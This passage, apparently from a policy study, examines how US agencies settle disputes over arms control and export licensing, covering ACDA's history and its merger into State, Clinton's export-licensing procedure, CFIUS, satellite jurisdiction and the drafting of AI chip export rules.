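The ABM Treaty was negotiated partly in secret and lasted thirty years, but its meaning changed with the officials who interpreted it, so stability depended on more than the White House of the day. Lawyers in Reagan's State and Defense Departments reinterpreted the treaty to allow work on space-based defences, and George H. W. Bush kept their reading. Participants in the original negotiations criticised that reading, and ACDA restored the narrower one under Bill Clinton, according to the National Security Archive,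 a research group that collects declassified documents. George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

### The case for multiple advocacy

The political scientist Alexander George proposed "multiple advocacy" as a way to keep central control without its blind spots. Rival officials argue their cases before the president, while someone else makes sure the debate is fair. George called this a "mixed system" because the centre manages the disagreement among officials instead of suppressing it or leaving them to bargain among themselves.

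George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, set three tasks for the executive. It must make sure that someone argues for each serious option. It must compensate for unequal resources, because an agency with a hundred analysts will otherwise beat one with five, whatever the merits. And it must spot and correct breakdowns in the process before they distort the president's choice. These tasks take time and require a president who is willing to listen.

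Nixon's system met the first requirement fairly well through the panel's options papers. It failed the third because Kissinger ran the debate while also advising the president and negotiating in secret, so he could not referee fairly when he had a private agreement to protect. In Reagan's first term, the advocates were forceful but had no effective referee. When Frank Carlucci became national security adviser after the Iran-Contra affair, he began bringing Shultz and Weinberger before Reagan, hearing each of them out and asking for a decision. That comes close to George's design, except that Carlucci also gave his own view.

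Koch described the Bush-era Ungroup as a consensus group, and its members mostly wanted the same treaty. Their success shows that a small, trusted team can work out details quickly, but it is poor evidence of how such a team would handle a deep conflict over goals.

I. M. Destler, a scholar of foreign policy organisation, doubted that George's scheme of multiple advocacy would deliver what it promised. He wrote that it shared a flaw with less sophisticated reforms, such as Nelson Rockefeller's plan for a "First Secretary" of the government (Destler 1972). His broader concern in those years was how presidents get the bureaucracy to act on their purposes, and he put more faith in a strong secretary of state who had the president's confidence. On this view, multiple advocacy improves the choice but does not make the departments carry it out. It also takes up a president's time, and a president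 who prefers to decide alone will ignore it. Shultz's record in Reagan's second term supports Destler's preference, although it depended on Reagan's backing and on a national security adviser who did not compete with Shultz.

*Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* reviewed three decades of later research and warned that advisers may conform too much or fight destructively. It found some value in appointing a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured option, despite serious difficulties in practice. An official who argues a case only because they were assigned to is easier to ignore than a department that believes it.

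The White House also had trouble carrying out its decision on biological weapons. The 1972 treaty banning them had no verification system, and in 1993 Clinton decided to seek more openness at sites that could make them. Elisa Harris, who handled the issue on his NSC staff, said every agency opposed the change. The agencies had argued their case fully and lost, but more than seven years later Harris was still struggling to turn the decision into negotiating positions, with the departments resisting and their leaders indifferent.

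## What a separate arms control agency added

Multiple advocacy works only if someone argues seriously for each option, and before 1961 limiting arms was no department's main job. Dwight Eisenhower had given the task to a White House aide, Harold Stassen, who clashed with Secretary of State John Foster Dulles. John F. Kennedy wanted a permanent agency for arms control, and Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) in September 1961.

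*A Return to Arms Control and Non-Proliferation Process* (Graham, 2008) gives the main reason for keeping ACDA out of the State Department. Diplomats try to keep good relations with other countries, and pressing Pakistan about nuclear weapons or accusing Russia of breaking a treaty damages those relations. Inside State, the officials responsible for relations with the country concerned would usually win the argument. Thomas Graham had worked at ACDA and was asking the Senate to bring it back, so his account of its achievements needs checking. But Secretary of State Dean Rusk also supported the 1961 bill to create ACDA, arguing that disarmament raised scientific and military problems his department was not designed to handle.

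### What Congress gave the agency

The *Arms Control and Disarmament Act* (U.S. Congress, 1961) made the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) the principal adviser on arms control to both the president and the secretary of state. He had "primary responsibility" for the subject within the government, but he exercised it, and negotiated, under the secretary's direction. He answered to the president on research. He could pay universities and companies for studies, and he coordinated other agencies' arms control research. He could not commit the country to disarm without a treaty or a further act of Congress.

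The director's right to take a dispute to the president was weaker than his title implied. Congress authorised the president to set up procedures for hearing the director's side of a major disagreement with the Pentagon or another agency, but did not require him to.

The agency was tiny, with 170 permanent full-time staff in 1968 and money for another 79 military and foreign service officers on loan, according to *Information on ACDA's Personnel and Budget Levels and Related Matters* (1983), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO). Its budget for fiscal year 1983 was about $16 million. A single Pentagon weapons programme could cost more than $50 million a year, three times the budget of the agency that was supposed to assess its effect on arms control.

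### The treaty and the NATO force

In 1964 the Johnson administration had two conflicting goals. It wanted to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, but it also wanted to create a nuclear force shared by NATO allies, partly to give West Germany a role in nuclear decisions without weapons of its own. The Soviet Union refused to sign any agreement that allowed such a force. In April Johnson decided to keep pursuing the force and to try to finish negotiating it by the end of the year.

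The U.S. Department of State's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration*, ACDA's formerly secret history, describes how the agency's director, William Foster, and his deputy, Adrian Fisher, kept reopening the question. In May Foster proposed offering the Soviet Union an agreement that simply banned non-nuclear countries from making nuclear weapons, which would avoid the dispute over NATO. In June Fisher warned that delay could mean losing "our last chances to close the floodgates". The Committee of Principals, a cabinet-level group that Rusk chaired, did not accept their proposals.

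Foster tried again in August, shortly before China's first nuclear test, and predicted a world of ten nuclear powers and later twenty. State Department officials replied that his proposed assurances to Moscow would harm relations with West Germany and disrupt work on the NATO force. The Joint Chiefs also thought the timing was wrong. Instead of calling the Principals together, Rusk set up another committee. In November Rusk suggested that it might sometimes be desirable for Japan and India to have their own nuclear weapons.

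By April 1965 the negotiations on the NATO force were far behind schedule, and Foster pointed out that the United States might end up with neither the force nor a treaty. He suggested wording that would neither permit nor forbid the transfer of nuclear weapons to groups of states. A week later the Principals agreed to tell the Soviet Union that they had such an agreement in mind.

State officials could still undercut that decision in their daily work. In July they drafted a telegram telling the American representative at NATO that a treaty should not rule out the force. ACDA objected and wanted to add that the policy was under review, but State removed the addition without consulting the agency. When Fisher protested, a State official answered that ACDA should have gone to Rusk or the White House if it felt so strongly. An agency of a few hundred people could hardly appeal to them over every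 telegram. The draft treaty the United States presented in August still left room for a European nuclear force.

ACDA's technical knowledge proved useful the following summer. Soviet diplomats had said their real worry was West German "physical access" to nuclear weapons, so Rusk drafted a treaty banning it. Fisher pointed out that allied troops already transported American warheads and attached them to their own aircraft. A ban on physical access would therefore have given the Soviet Union grounds to challenge arrangements NATO wanted to keep. The chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission and a senior State official had similar doubts, and Rusk dropped the idea. ACDA had also made a mistake on this point. Foster had just told the disarmament conference in Geneva, in a statement drafted by an officer on the Joint Staff, that allies could do none of these things.

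Fisher proposed a simpler promise not to "transfer" nuclear weapons, and in July 1966 he showed it to the Soviet negotiator as a personal idea. By 28 September the two sides had tentatively agreed on a version of the first article of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They presented identical drafts in August 1967 and signed the treaty on 1 July 1968.

The Atomic Energy Commission and some members of Congress pushed harder than ACDA for compulsory international inspection of civilian nuclear plants. The commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was "dismayed" in August 1965 to learn that the American delegation had retreated to a weaker clause. In January 1966, Foster and Fisher opposed the commission's attempt to include a commitment to inspections in a presidential message because they feared allies would object. Officials whose main task is to reach an agreement may be too willing to give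 up the parts that make it enforceable, so a specialist agency still needs others to challenge it.

### Would the treaty have come anyway?

Graham argues that ACDA advocated the treaty almost alone within the executive branch, and that without an independent agency the treaty might never have existed. Considerable evidence contradicts the second claim. Ireland had been promoting the idea at the United Nations since 1959, and the General Assembly unanimously approved an Irish resolution in 1961. Britain and Canada both had draft treaties by mid-1965. When the American ambassador in London warned that Britain might present its draft whatever its allies thought, Washington immediately reconsidered its position. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had already supported "intensified efforts" in December 1964. In January 1966, Senator John Pastore and 55 colleagues introduced a resolution backing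 a treaty without any specific prompting from ACDA.

The NATO force was also failing for other reasons. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) describes ACDA's role in the treaty as central, but notes that almost all European states and the Soviet Union opposed the force. The United States could not move on a treaty until it gave up the force.

Some of the outside pressure was less independent than it looks. The U.S. Department of State's *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation*, written by a panel under the former Pentagon official Roswell Gilpatric, concluded that a major American effort had promise of success. But ACDA had tried to influence that panel from the start. In *Program to Limit the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Foster had sent Rusk an outline that he hoped Gilpatric would use as a basis for the study. Most of the support inside the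 government came after ACDA had spent months making the case and losing.

The Soviet Union, Britain and the Senate all wanted some kind of treaty, so there would probably have been one without ACDA. The agency more plausibly affected its timing and wording. It had workable language ready when the NATO force stalled, and its officials then negotiated the compromise. How much time this saved is unknown, but a delay could have given more countries time to build nuclear weapons, and each new nuclear power would have made it harder to persuade the others to sign. American intelligence warned in the mid-1960s that as many as 15 countries had reasons to want the weapons.

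### The cuts after SALT I

ACDA's legal position did not protect it from a president who distrusted it. Nixon had kept its director, Gerard Smith, out of the private SALT negotiations. After Senator Henry Jackson criticised the 1972 agreements, the White House cut ACDA's budget by 30 per cent. Nixon's press secretary described what remained as "a research and staffing agency".

GAO's figures show that permanent full-time staff fell from 168 at the end of fiscal 1972 to 141 a year later, and the allocation for officers on loan fell from 70 to 35 in the year after that. Graham credits the next director, Fred Iklé, with restoring the agency. By 1979 it had 199 permanent staff, more than before the cuts.

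The agency declined again. GAO's *The Functions and Activities of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (1983) found its staffing at the lowest point in several years as arms control issues were becoming more numerous and complex. The Reagan administration then increased the agency's budget under a new director, Kenneth Adelman. His office told GAO that he had attended all six National Security Council meetings on arms control with the president since his confirmation, and had met privately with the national security adviser almost every week he was in Washington.

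That kind of access gave the agency little influence. The Stimson Center's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (1992) judged that the most influential arms control advisers under Reagan and George H. W. Bush had worked at State. A 1993 magazine article, *Arms control agency faces uncertain future*, observed that the agency's standing had risen and fallen with its director's clout. That clout depended largely on the president, who appointed the director and decided whether to listen to him.

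### Arms control impact statements

In 1975, Congress tried to restore some of ACDA's influence by requiring the executive branch to send a "complete statement" of the likely effect on arms control with each budget request for nuclear weapons and other large military programmes. It also gave ACDA's director a right to detailed information about those programmes. Staats (1977), then head of GAO, reviewed the first two years of these statements in *Statements That Analyze Effects of Proposed Programs on Arms Control Need Improvement*.

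The first statements reached Congress in August 1976, after it had authorised that year's defence budget. An ACDA official estimated that 70 programmes might need statements, but the executive branch sent 16. Most were no longer than a paragraph and overwhelmingly favourable. The next set contained 26 statements and a list of 76 other programmes that supposedly had no effect on arms control. The Congressional Research Service thought about half of those 76 also needed statements.

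In the first year the Pentagon and the energy research agency drafted the statements on their own programmes. One defence official complained that Congress had asked them to shoot themselves in the foot. ACDA's officials did not want to take over the drafting, because they relied on the Pentagon for information they needed in negotiations. Their caution was reasonable, since defence officials who had once answered questions by telephone began asking ACDA's staff to come in and explain what they wanted and why. Sometimes they let the staff read a document but not take notes. ACDA could appeal against such refusals but was reluctant to.

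In the second year, a member of the National Security Council staff drafted the defence statements from ACDA's internal analyses. Staats compared ten of these analyses with the final versions. ACDA's were longer, but only a few listed drawbacks that the versions sent to Congress left out. White House editing therefore doesn't explain why the statements were so thin. ACDA spent 6,400 staff-hours on that year's statements, roughly three people's work for a year, and its director testified that much of this time was spent arguing with other agencies about what the law required.

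Staats still thought the statements could be useful, and the Carter administration promised to give ACDA most of the work. GAO's *Improved Procedures Needed for Identifying Programs Requiring Arms Control Impact Statements* (1978) found that 300 budget items now met the legal criteria and that the statements covered only about half of them. ACDA officials considered some of the missing items unimportant and had overlooked others, partly because they had worked from the previous year's budget. Congress dropped the requirement in 1994, according to *22 U.S.C. Chapter 35*.

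An agency with a legal duty to criticise others will find it hard to do so when they control the evidence. CAISI needs AI companies' consent to test their models, so it could have the same difficulty if Congress asked it for frank public assessments.

### The merger into State

By the early 1990s, ACDA's critics could argue that it duplicated other agencies and no longer had much influence. The Heritage Foundation's *Abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* proposed eliminating functions that other departments could perform better. It cited the State Department's inspector general, who had found in December 1992 that ACDA "has lost ground to other agencies". He had interviewed hundreds of experts and found no consensus on whether a separate agency had a role, but he recommended revitalising ACDA.

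The Stimson Center agreed that other departments had acquired much of ACDA's expertise. But it doubted that the Chemical Weapons Convention would have been ready to sign without ACDA's technical knowledge, institutional memory and prodding. It also thought that other departments had weak records on non-proliferation and on carrying out treaties. This work continues for years after a president has moved on to other issues, which is a good argument for giving it to permanent specialists.

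Bill Clinton initially sided with ACDA. GAO's *ACDA Revitalization* (1993) noted that he had followed two independent studies that both favoured a stronger, independent agency. According to Graham, State was the only department to dissent. Then the Republicans won Congress in 1994, and Senator Jesse Helms, the new chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, pressed to merge ACDA and two other agencies into State. Helms could also hold up approval of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that best demonstrated ACDA's value, and it became a bargaining chip in the agency's abolition. In December 1996 the White House told ACDA's director, John Holum, that the agency's independence had to end.

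Holum negotiated terms meant to preserve an independent voice on arms control inside the State Department. A new under secretary would attend every National Security Council meeting on arms control and could send memoranda to the president through the secretary of state. The secretary could add comments but had to pass the memoranda on. Clinton put the right to attend meetings into a presidential directive in June 1998, and the merger took effect on 1 April 1999.

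The arrangement did not last. In 2005 Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice merged the arms control and non-proliferation bureaus, and Graham says there was no longer any interest in the under secretary's separate seat or access to the president. Wulf (2008) also told the Senate that losing expertise and organisational capacity had made it harder for the United States to pursue arms control.

Graham links the merger to several policy changes under George W. Bush, including withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. This link is less convincing, because Bush would have chosen ACDA's director too. ACDA had not stopped Reagan's lawyers from reinterpreting the same treaty, although it reversed their reading under Clinton.

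Graham's better argument is that a weakened agency is easier to restore than one that has been absorbed. Iklé could rebuild ACDA after Nixon's cuts because its legal mandate and organisation were still there. Once State had absorbed ACDA's staff and merged their bureaus, a sympathetic president would have to reassemble the expertise as well as change the policy. Graham therefore wanted Congress to recreate the agency or at least write the 1998 terms into law. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation later set out similar options, including a separate agency either outside State or within it.

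## How export licensing settles disputes between agencies

Congress created a separate agency for arms control, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA). For exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, presidents have instead had departments with opposing missions argue their cases in a single procedure. ACDA had a vote in that procedure, alongside Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, until the agency closed in 1999.

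The departments disagree because they have different jobs. Commerce promotes American sales abroad, Defense protects the military's technical lead, and State has to persuade allies to accept restrictions that cost their companies money. In the 1980s they fought over computers, machine tools and energy equipment for the Soviet bloc. After Poland's government declared martial law in December 1981, Reagan stopped American companies from supplying equipment for a gas pipeline between Siberia and Western Europe. The following June he extended the ban to those companies' European subsidiaries and licensees. The Pentagon favoured a hard line, while State worried about the allies. Britain and France told companies in their countries to honour their contracts, and Reagan dropped the sanctions in November 1982.

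Commerce and the Pentagon also quarrelled for years over ordinary licences. Richard Perle and his staff at the Pentagon thought Commerce was approving goods that strengthened the Soviet military. In 1985 Reagan gave the Pentagon a say over some sales to friendly countries, from which goods might reach the Soviet bloc. Critics also objected that Commerce's International Trade Administration both promoted and licensed exports. The department moved licensing into a separate office in 1987, according to AllGov's *Bureau of Industry and Security*, and that office later became BIS. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023), the committee's Republican chairman, Michael McCaul, still objected that BIS belonged to the government's lead export promotion agency.

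### Ninety days from application to president

Bill Clinton set up the present procedure in Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls* (1995). In an accompanying message, he told Congress that licensing would become more efficient and transparent for exporters while security interests remained "fully protected".

Suppose an American company applies to sell a precision measuring machine to an aircraft factory in India. Commerce has nine days to check the application, ask the company for anything missing and send it to the other departments. State, Defense and Energy may review any application but can waive review of types that don't concern them. Each has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that wants a denial must give its reasons and cite the statute and regulation behind them. If a department misses the deadline, Commerce may assume it has no objection.

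If the departments disagree, the application goes to the Operating Committee, a group of career officials. Its chair, appointed by the commerce secretary, listens to the other members and then decides alone. A department that disagrees with the decision can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where assistant secretaries vote. Further appeals go to the Export Administration Review Board, made up of cabinet secretaries, and finally to the president.

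| Stage | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| First check | Commerce | 9 days |
| Review | State, Defense and Energy each make a recommendation | 30 days |
| Operating Committee | The chair, a Commerce appointee | 14 days |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority of assistant secretaries; Commerce chairs | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority of cabinet secretaries; Commerce chairs | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide |
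| President | The president | 5 days to appeal, no limit on the decision |

These limits add up to 90 days, by which time the government must have decided the case or sent it to the president. The wait can be much longer because the clock stops while the company answers questions, officials abroad check the buyer, or a foreign government considers giving assurances about how the buyer will use the goods.

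A Senate-confirmed official must sign the first appeal, and the head of the department must sign later ones. In the cheap-talk models, an agency can exaggerate without giving anything up. Here an appeal takes up senior officials' time, so it is better evidence that the department really cares. The signature requirement also discourages appeals over small objections that may be sound, as ACDA found when it could not take every disputed telegram to the secretary of state.

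Commerce has a form of agenda control at the lowest level, because its chair's decision is final unless an agency appeals within five days. At higher levels, it has one vote, equal to the others. The order originally created five votes, but ACDA's closure left four, so ties are possible, and the order has no rule for breaking them.

### What the escalation figures mean

Public evidence on how often departments escalate cases is poor. The figures that members of Congress cite came from BIS and cover fiscal years 2017 to 2019. *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for “Win-At-All-Costs” Approach* (McClafferty and Mince, 2023) reports that Operating Committee decisions made without consensus rose by 60 per cent over that period.

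In the House debate published in the Congressional Record as *Review of Interagency Dispute Resolution Process* (2024), Representative Richard McCormick took this 60 per cent increase to mean that Commerce had ignored everyone else's objections 60 per cent of the time. But a growth rate doesn't show how many cases there were without a starting number. The increase could have been from 50 cases to 80, or from 500 to 800. BIS processed 37,943 applications in 2023, so either 80 or 800 would be a small share of the total.

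Even a full count of disputes would be hard to interpret, because departments sometimes escalate a case to get information rather than to block a sale. In GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), officials from the reviewing departments said they had sometimes recommended denial just to trigger the dispute procedure, in which everyone receives more information. BIS processes applications on an unclassified system and sends them to the other departments through a classified one that the Pentagon runs. It keeps its reports on foreign buyers on a separate classified website that few people outside BIS can open, and the Energy Department's reviewers don't always know that a report exists.

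GAO also found that the Operating Committee's decisions did not always settle disputes. The Pentagon said BIS had removed conditions from seven licences after the committee had agreed to them. BIS acknowledged doing so for five. It said the conditions on three of these repeated assurances the exporter had already given, and those on the other two covered items or uses that weren't part of the sale. That may be true, but BIS had not asked the departments that wanted the conditions. Pentagon staff discovered the changes by chance, while searching old licences for precedents, so there may be others. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to consult before changing conditions.

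### Should the departments vote?

McCaul's report proposed replacing the chair's decision with a majority vote, especially for exports to China. Congress had already passed a provision in 2018, reproduced in Civic Source's *Section 4822*, under which disputes over commercial communications satellites, the hottest parts of jet engines, and emerging technology "may be decided by majority vote". McCormick told the House that the chair usually decides without calling a vote. His bill would change "may" to "shall" and extend the provision to exports to Russia and to countries under an American arms embargo, which include China.

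The change would be smaller than its supporters and critics suggest. The four departments would vote, and the chair would decide if they split evenly, so Commerce would probably get its way with one ally and lose only when the other three united against it. That may happen fairly often. According to McCormick, the chair seems to have taken a position that only one other member supported in more than 10 per cent of cases. If that member was Commerce's own representative, a vote could have reversed those decisions.

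But three united departments can already win by appealing to the assistant secretaries. Either they did not care enough to appeal, or the five-day limit and the need for a senior signature deterred them. McCaul's report raised the five-day limit as a problem, according to AJOT's *Key Republican Slams Lax Enforcement of China Tech Trade Curbs*. Allowing more time to appeal would be a simpler remedy, though it would slow disputed cases.

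McCormick's Democratic colleague Susan Wild supported the bill for almost the opposite reason. She thought deciding tied cases quickly would reduce appeals and speed up licensing. The House passed the bill in March 2024. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where it died, according to The Lobby News' *H.R. 6602*. McCormick tried again in March 2026 with a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 44 to 0 the next month, according to WTFVote's *Export Dispute Resolution Act*. In June, McCormick's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* offered the same text as an addition to a larger bill.

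### The slowdown of 2025 and 2026

Clinton's procedure formally remained in place in 2025, but licensing under it became much less reliable. Soon after Trump returned to office, BIS told its licensing officers to suspend all processing, and the pause lasted months, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025) describes a proposal in Project 2025, a conservative plan for the new administration, to give lead authority over disputes to the BIS undersecretary instead of an assistant secretary. GAO's April 2025 description of the procedure still includes the original stages.

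BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 puts the average processing time in calendar 2025 at 62 days, under the 90-day limit. BIS processed about 30,500 applications, a fifth fewer than in 2023. The average had already risen from 38 days in 2023 to 60 in 2024, under Biden, though critics blame the Trump administration for the increase since 2023. A 43-day government shutdown also interrupted work in late 2025.

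Exporters describe much longer waits. In CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, 56 per cent of the companies surveyed reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and a third reported more than 300. Companies in the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US Export Licensing Regime Eroding Competitiveness with China* (2026) said some applications had been pending for one to two years. Only 30 per cent of them believed that BIS followed its own procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent, compared with 47 per cent who believed this of the other export control agencies.

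Companies with grievances are more likely to answer such surveys, and those selling to China face the hardest reviews. The official average is also biased because it covers only licences that BIS processed during the year, so undecided applications do not raise it. A system that decided easy cases quickly and left hard ones undecided would report a good average.

In July 2026, a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) cited reports that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely and noted that Commerce had lost about a fifth of its staff. MarineLink reported that some BIS staff complained that Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary since March 2025, had micromanaged the bureau. BIS, however, says part of the change is because it has stopped "rubber-stamping" applications.

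Whatever its cause, the slowdown exposed a gap in the order, whose deadlines bind the reviewing departments much more firmly than they bind Commerce, the department in charge. The Pentagon loses its say if it is late, but if Commerce is late, it faces no consequence and the exporter waits. Departments can appeal a decision but ordinarily can't appeal the lack of one, although a cabinet secretary may ask the Review Board to take up a matter. Exporters can't use the order to sue, because Clinton stated that it created no enforceable rights.

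Members of Congress have tried to reduce these delays. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog* describes an April 2026 bill that would direct BIS to decide within 90 days, which Clinton had already ordered in 1995. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June may do more good. It would require BIS to report how many applications it refers to each department, how many have waited at least 90 days, and whether the delay came from other departments or from its own backlog. Congress could then at least tell whether disputes or neglect were causing the delays.

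### Foreign investment review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) handles a similar conflict under different rules. It reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks. Treasury, which generally wants foreign investment, chairs the committee and usually leads each case jointly with a department that knows the industry involved. The nine voting members include Commerce, Defense, State, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security.

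Treasury chairs the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), but it cannot overrule the other members the way the Operating Committee's chair can. The members look for consensus, often by requiring the buyer to accept conditions such as keeping foreign staff away from sensitive data. By statute, they have 45 days for a review and another 45 for an investigation, which they can extend by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. The president then has 15 days to decide whether to block the deal. Companies often withdraw and refile when time is short, so these deadlines are also less strict than they look.

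Delay also affects the two processes differently. An exporter cannot ship without a licence, so an undecided application has the same effect as a denial. Many foreign buyers can legally complete a purchase without CFIUS approval, so the committee has a reason to act promptly. If it misses a deal, the government may have to undo it years later. In 2025, for example, Trump ordered a Chinese company to sell Jupiter Systems, an American video equipment maker it had already acquired. According to *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*, a law firm's analysis of the official figures, that year the committee looked into 90 deals that the parties had not submitted. It opened formal inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine.

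Consensus among nine members takes a great deal of work, and CFIUS can manage it because it has few cases. It received 209 full notices and 116 short declarations in 2024. BIS processed more than 90 times as many applications in 2025. Frontier models are closer in number to CFIUS cases than to BIS applications, since the leading labs release only a few each year, while chip shipments look more like ordinary licensing.

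CFIUS has not been able to settle the largest disputes either. In December 2024 its members told Biden that they could not agree on whether Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, should buy U.S. Steel. Biden blocked the purchase in January. Trump ordered a new review and allowed the purchase in June, with conditions that gave the government a special share in the company. The committee, the law and the buyer had not changed. Trump got better terms than Biden was offered, but the two presidents plainly also differed about what they would accept from a close ally.

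### Satellites change hands

The government can also settle a conflict by giving responsibility for the subject to a different department. It did this three times with commercial communications satellites, which makes them an unusually useful test.

The State Department had controlled most commercial communications satellites as munitions. Warren Christopher, Clinton's first secretary of state, wanted to keep that control, but the Commerce Department took the matter to Clinton, who moved the satellites to Commerce's control in 1996. He softened the change by requiring the Operating Committee to decide satellite cases by majority vote, so that its chair, who came from Commerce, could not approve them alone.

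A scandal soon followed the transfer. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket had crashed while carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral. Engineers from Loral and its competitor Hughes helped review China's investigation of the crash. A House committee under Christopher Cox concluded in 1999 that American companies had given China information that could improve its rockets and perhaps its missiles. Congress had already returned satellite licensing to State through a 1998 law that took effect in March 1999.

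The Loral case is weak evidence against Commerce, because the satellite had gone to China under a State Department licence and the crash came before satellite licensing moved to Commerce. Cox's committee cited stronger evidence from 1995, when a Commerce official let Hughes share its findings on another failed Chinese launch with China without consulting State or the Pentagon. That case supports guaranteeing other departments a review, which Clinton's order had begun to do by the time Commerce took over satellite licensing.

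Industry blamed the State Department's control for a fall in the American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue, which by industry's figures went from above 60 per cent in the late 1990s to near 40 per cent a decade later. Under State's rules, one American component could bring a whole foreign satellite under American export controls. A European manufacturer, Thales Alenia Space, began to advertise satellites without American parts, and China launched some of them.

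It is unclear how much of the decline the rules caused. Orders collapsed after the telecommunications bust of 2000, and European manufacturers had become stronger competitors regardless of the rules. Customers also buy so few large satellites each year that a handful of contracts can shift market shares substantially. The security benefit is equally hard to measure. The controls kept American engineers away from Chinese launches, but China improved its rockets without their help and bought satellites from Europe.

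In 2012 the Defense and State Departments concluded that most communications satellites could safely leave the munitions list. In January 2013 Congress restored the president's power to move them but kept the ban on exports to China, and most moved to Commerce's control in 2014. This history shows that moving authority can have large effects, but not how much the choice of department mattered, because each move also changed the legal rules that the department applied.

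### Obama's plan for one agency

Barack Obama's administration wanted to stop moving items back and forth between the State and Commerce control lists. In April 2010 Defense Secretary Robert Gates proposed four changes: one list of controlled goods, one licensing agency, one body to coordinate enforcement, and one computer system. At the time, a company that misread which list covered its product could break the law by asking the wrong department. Kevin Wolf, who led much of the work at Commerce, later argued to Congress for clearer rules because companies cannot comply with regulations they do not understand, and the controls then fail in their purpose (Wolf 2016, *Opening Remarks of Kevin J. Wolf*).

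The officials made the most progress on the lists. They never merged them, but by January 2017 they had rewritten most of State's list and moved thousands of less sensitive military parts to Commerce's. Trump's first administration moved many firearms to Commerce's list in March 2020. The boundary seems to have become clearer. According to GAO's figures, BIS reviewed 1,203 requests about which agency had jurisdiction over an item in 2013 and 191 in 2023.

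Commerce took on the work without adding the staff to do it. Licence applications rose by 53 per cent over the same decade, while the branch of BIS that reviews them went from 217 positions in 2013 to 218 in 2024. This may explain some of the delay that began before 2025.

Obama created a centre in Homeland Security in 2010 to coordinate enforcement, but Commerce, Homeland Security and the FBI kept their own investigators. The Pentagon's USXPORTS was meant to become the common computer system. GAO's account of officials asking for a denial in order to see a document suggests that this plan had made little progress by 2025.

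The single licensing agency was never created because Congress never passed the law it required. State controlled munitions exports under the Arms Export Control Act, while Commerce controlled exports of other goods under separate legislation. Different Senate committees oversaw the two systems, and one would have lost its role in a merger. The administration could rewrite the control lists on its own authority, so it focused on that. In the White House's *Administration of Reformed Export Controls* (2013), Obama redelegated his powers under the Arms Export Control Act, keeping State in charge of munitions.

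A single agency would have ended disputes over who controls an item, but officials concerned with trade and officials concerned with military risk would still have argued about whether to sell it. They would have argued within the agency, and the president would have heard less of it. Under the present system, a secretary of defense who loses can write to the president. The head of a division in a merged agency probably would not have that right.

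### Cases and goals

Rules work well for recurring questions that officials can answer from evidence, such as whether a factory is likely to divert a machine to a missile programme. The departments can disagree about such a case, vote and accept the result, because they will meet again on the next one.

The procedures for resolving licensing disputes do much less to settle what the controls are for. Clinton's order requires the Review Board to consider foreign policy, national security, the domestic economy and the spread of weapons, but doesn't specify how to weigh them. This hardly matters when the buyer is in a friendly country. When the buyer is in China, an official who wants to keep American companies selling there and one who wants to slow the country's technical progress will disagree about nearly every licence, and deciding one case gives neither of them a reason to change their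 mind about the next. Besides its proposal on voting, McCaul's report recommended that BIS deny all exports to China of goods controlled for national security, which would decide the goal in advance and leave little to vote on.

Licensing decisions depend heavily on goals set from above. BIS's 2025 report compares the more than 2,100 licences that the Biden administration granted for companies on the Entity List, BIS's list of restricted foreign buyers, with the 16 new ones granted in the last three quarters of 2025. The periods differ in length, and BIS chose the comparison to flatter its current leaders. Even so, procedure can't explain so large a change, because the same order governed licensing in both periods.

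Presidents have responded by taking the larger decisions away from the committees. Under both Trump and Biden, the White House began "exerting more control" over BIS, according to McCaul's report, as covered in Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *McCaul Report Calls for Export Control Reform*. That control has since extended to the wording of rules. When BIS issued a rule on remote access to advanced AI chips on 15 November 2026, it described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026).

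## Who writes the rules on AI chip exports

Commerce normally writes its own export rules. BIS said that Treasury and the NSC had written the November rule on remote access, which suggested that the normal arrangement had failed. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, told Waldvogel and colleagues that the wording made Commerce look "dragged kicking and screaming over the finish line".

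### From draft to binding rule

BIS staff usually write the first draft of an export rule, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 puts the commerce secretary in charge of controls on goods with civilian and military uses. BIS sends the draft to State, Defense and Energy, whose officials ask for changes. If the rule is significant, an office in the Office of Management and Budget reviews it and shares it with other interested agencies. NSC staff may call meetings to settle disagreements. A senior BIS official then signs the rule, and BIS publishes it in the Federal Register.

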